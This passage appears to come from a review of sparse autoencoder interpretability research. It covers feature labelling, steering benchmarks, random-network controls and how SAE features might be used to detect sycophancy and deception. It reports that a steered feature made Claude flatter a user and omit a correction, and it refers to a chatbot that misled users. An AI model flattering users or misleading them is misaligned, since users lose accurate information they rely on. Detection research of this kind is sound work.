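A label based on the text that activates a feature can differ from one based on the words the feature promotes when amplified. For example, one feature fires mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it promotes words about war. Either label alone would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

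The researchers compared the labels with an input test and an output test. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature. In the output test, the model was shown three sets of texts and had to pick the set produced by steering with the feature. Labels written from inputs usually did better on the input test and labels written from outputs on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of label generally gave the best results on both tests.

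The researchers also compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together. Since the researchers included only labels that passed both tests, disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

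Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured what activates a feature separately from its effect on the model's output, without using written labels. They scored each feature on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on one of those tokens, and the output score measures how much more the model produces them when the feature is amplified. Features rarely scored high on both. In Gemma 2, features in early layers tended to have high input scores, and those in late layers tended to have high output scores.

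A feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature that promotes the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Someone who chose features by the texts that activate them would have picked the first and overlooked the second.

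Choosing features by output score also improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had been ineffective. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this filtering raised the steering score to 0.55, almost three times the score AxBench had reported for SAEs. The researchers' own score before filtering, 0.29, is a fairer baseline, and in a later layer filtering raised the score only from 0.39 to 0.47. Prompting the model scored above 1.07 in the comparisons at both layers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a selection rule that did better than the output score, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms that activation statistics alone are not the best way to choose features for steering.

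All these methods describe outputs as lists of tokens, which works much better for "hair" than for "sycophancy", because no small set of words distinguishes a flattering reply from an honest one. Arad and colleagues found low values for both scores in the middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues found their features for sycophancy and deception in Claude. Features there may have no clear function, but more likely they represent things that don't correspond to single tokens.

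### Reading a feature's function from the weights

One can also examine a feature without running any text through the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's encoder vector with the model's vectors for input tokens, and its decoder direction with those for output tokens. A feature passed their test if the ten tokens it matched best were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. For example, a feature that matched "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" passed.

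In the two Gemma 2 models, about 24% and 26% of features passed the output-side test. These percentages depend on cutoffs the researchers chose by hand, so they don't show that three-quarters of features are meaningless. Some of the others may have effects that a list of tokens doesn't capture. For example, Liu and Deng note that a feature can change which earlier words the next layer attends to.

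The researchers checked the method by setting features to zero and measuring the change in the score of each feature's best-matching token. For comparison, they removed a feature of similar size that fired at the same position but had failed the test. The features that passed had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This is good evidence that they influence the predicted tokens, which is a narrow form of the control claim. The evidence wouldn't show whether "trust" or "distrust" is the right label, because the same feature matched both words.

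### Untrained networks and dictionaries built by hand

A label can get a high score on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups of SAEs had similar automatic label scores and reconstructed activations with similar accuracy.

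The single-token features that Bricken and colleagues found after shuffling a network's weights help explain this result. If such a feature fires on the token "fraud", the label "references to fraud" will predict its activity very well. The result shows that a high average score isn't evidence of anything the network learned, but it doesn't show that features of trained networks are meaningless. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend random networks as a routine control, together with measures of how abstract a feature is.

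A control for a "deception" label should repeat the search for the feature as well as the scoring. Researchers could search an untrained copy of the model for its best "deception" feature, using the same prompts and a dictionary of the same size, and then compare the two features on new texts. If the untrained copy's feature classifies the texts as well as the trained model's feature does, the texts must be easy to classify by their vocabulary.

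When researchers already know which variables a task depends on, they can also build a dictionary by hand, with one direction for each value of each variable, and check whether SAE features allow equally precise edits. For Othello, such a dictionary would have directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" at every square. If an SAE feature changed three squares at once where the hand-built direction changed one, the SAE would have combined squares that the network represents separately. But the comparison can mislead if the variables are wrong. A dictionary built for "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours" would have made a good SAE look bad, and there is no agreed list of variables for deception.

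### Comparison with human categories

Psychologists have long studied how people group things and which members of a group they find most typical. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Bolik and colleagues used data from these classic studies to test whether SAE features match human categories better than the activations they come from do. They measured the similarity of each pair of words as the number of features active on both words divided by the number active on either. They then used an algorithm to group the words and compared the groups with the human categories. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

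| Model | Activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The figures are for the best layer and, where there were several SAEs, the best SAE. Picking the best SAE favors the SAEs for Gemma, which had six each, but even there the advantage is small. So SAE features recover human categories to some extent, but mostly no better than the raw activations.

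In most categories, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the SAE similarities was close to zero. The activations did no better, which suggests that the mismatch comes more from the network, or from this way of measuring similarity, than from the SAEs. Bolik and colleagues also ran an experiment with adjectives, in which 20% to 60% of the features active on a plain noun typically became inactive.

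The study compares whole sets of features on concrete nouns, so it provides little evidence about any single feature for a mental state. It does give a reason for caution about borderline cases. Most people would call a flat denial a more typical lie than a true statement chosen to mislead, but a network may not rank examples of deception in the same order.

### Finding categories instead of looking them up

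Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that researchers have been using SAEs for the wrong tasks. They distinguish tasks that start with a known concept, such as making a model less sycophantic, from tasks that aim to discover one, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. SAEs have mostly disappointed on the first kind. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, SAE features added nothing to what ordinary probes could predict from the activations. In another, with 500 concepts, prompting and fine-tuning both steered better than SAEs did. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority.

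Peng and colleagues think this is unsurprising for detection, because a rebuilt activation can't contain more information about a text than the original. But an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts, whereas a probe can only look for a concept someone has already named. For example, an SAE trained on news headlines had features for protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions, and researchers could then check which features predicted readers' engagement. Peng and colleagues say that better methods, such as Arad and colleagues' way of choosing features, may make SAEs more competitive at steering.

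Their distinction suggests a better way to use SAEs to study deception. Researchers could collect replies that misled users and similar replies that didn't, and see which features differ, rather than search the dictionary for the word "deception". On the car dealer's chatbot, they might find a feature like "departs from the data sheet", which nobody would have thought to look for. Such features would supply the rival labels needed for a test on disputed cases, though their names would need the same tests as any other label.

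### Rewriting a "sycophancy" label

A label can claim only as much as the tests behind it. The feature that Templeton and colleagues call "sycophantic praise" is easy to shorten to "sycophancy", which suggests that it covers every way of telling users what they want to hear. A fuller entry for the same feature would look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Location | Feature 847,723 in a dictionary of about 1 million, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet |
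| Detected | Lavish praise addressed to somebody, in examples chosen from the texts on which the feature fires most strongly |
| Changed | At five times its maximum, the feature made Claude call a user a genius and leave out a correction |
| Inputs | For detection, two public text collections without conversations between users and Claude; for steering, a conversation about who invented a saying |
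| Open | Whether the feature fires on deserved praise or on agreement with false claims, and how its coverage changes in larger dictionaries |

If the entry needs a short name, "lavish praise" fits this evidence better than "sycophancy", which implies that the praise is insincere and also covers agreeing with false claims such as 18 − 12 = 5. The dictionary size belongs in the entry because feature splitting and absorption can change what such a feature covers in a larger SAE.

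Nobody could write such an entry by hand for a million features, but developers usually cite only a few features as evidence about a model's behavior. The entry also makes errors easier to correct. If the feature turned out to be inactive when Claude flatters users in ordinary conversation, the developer would have to stop using it as a detector there, but the steering result would still be valid.
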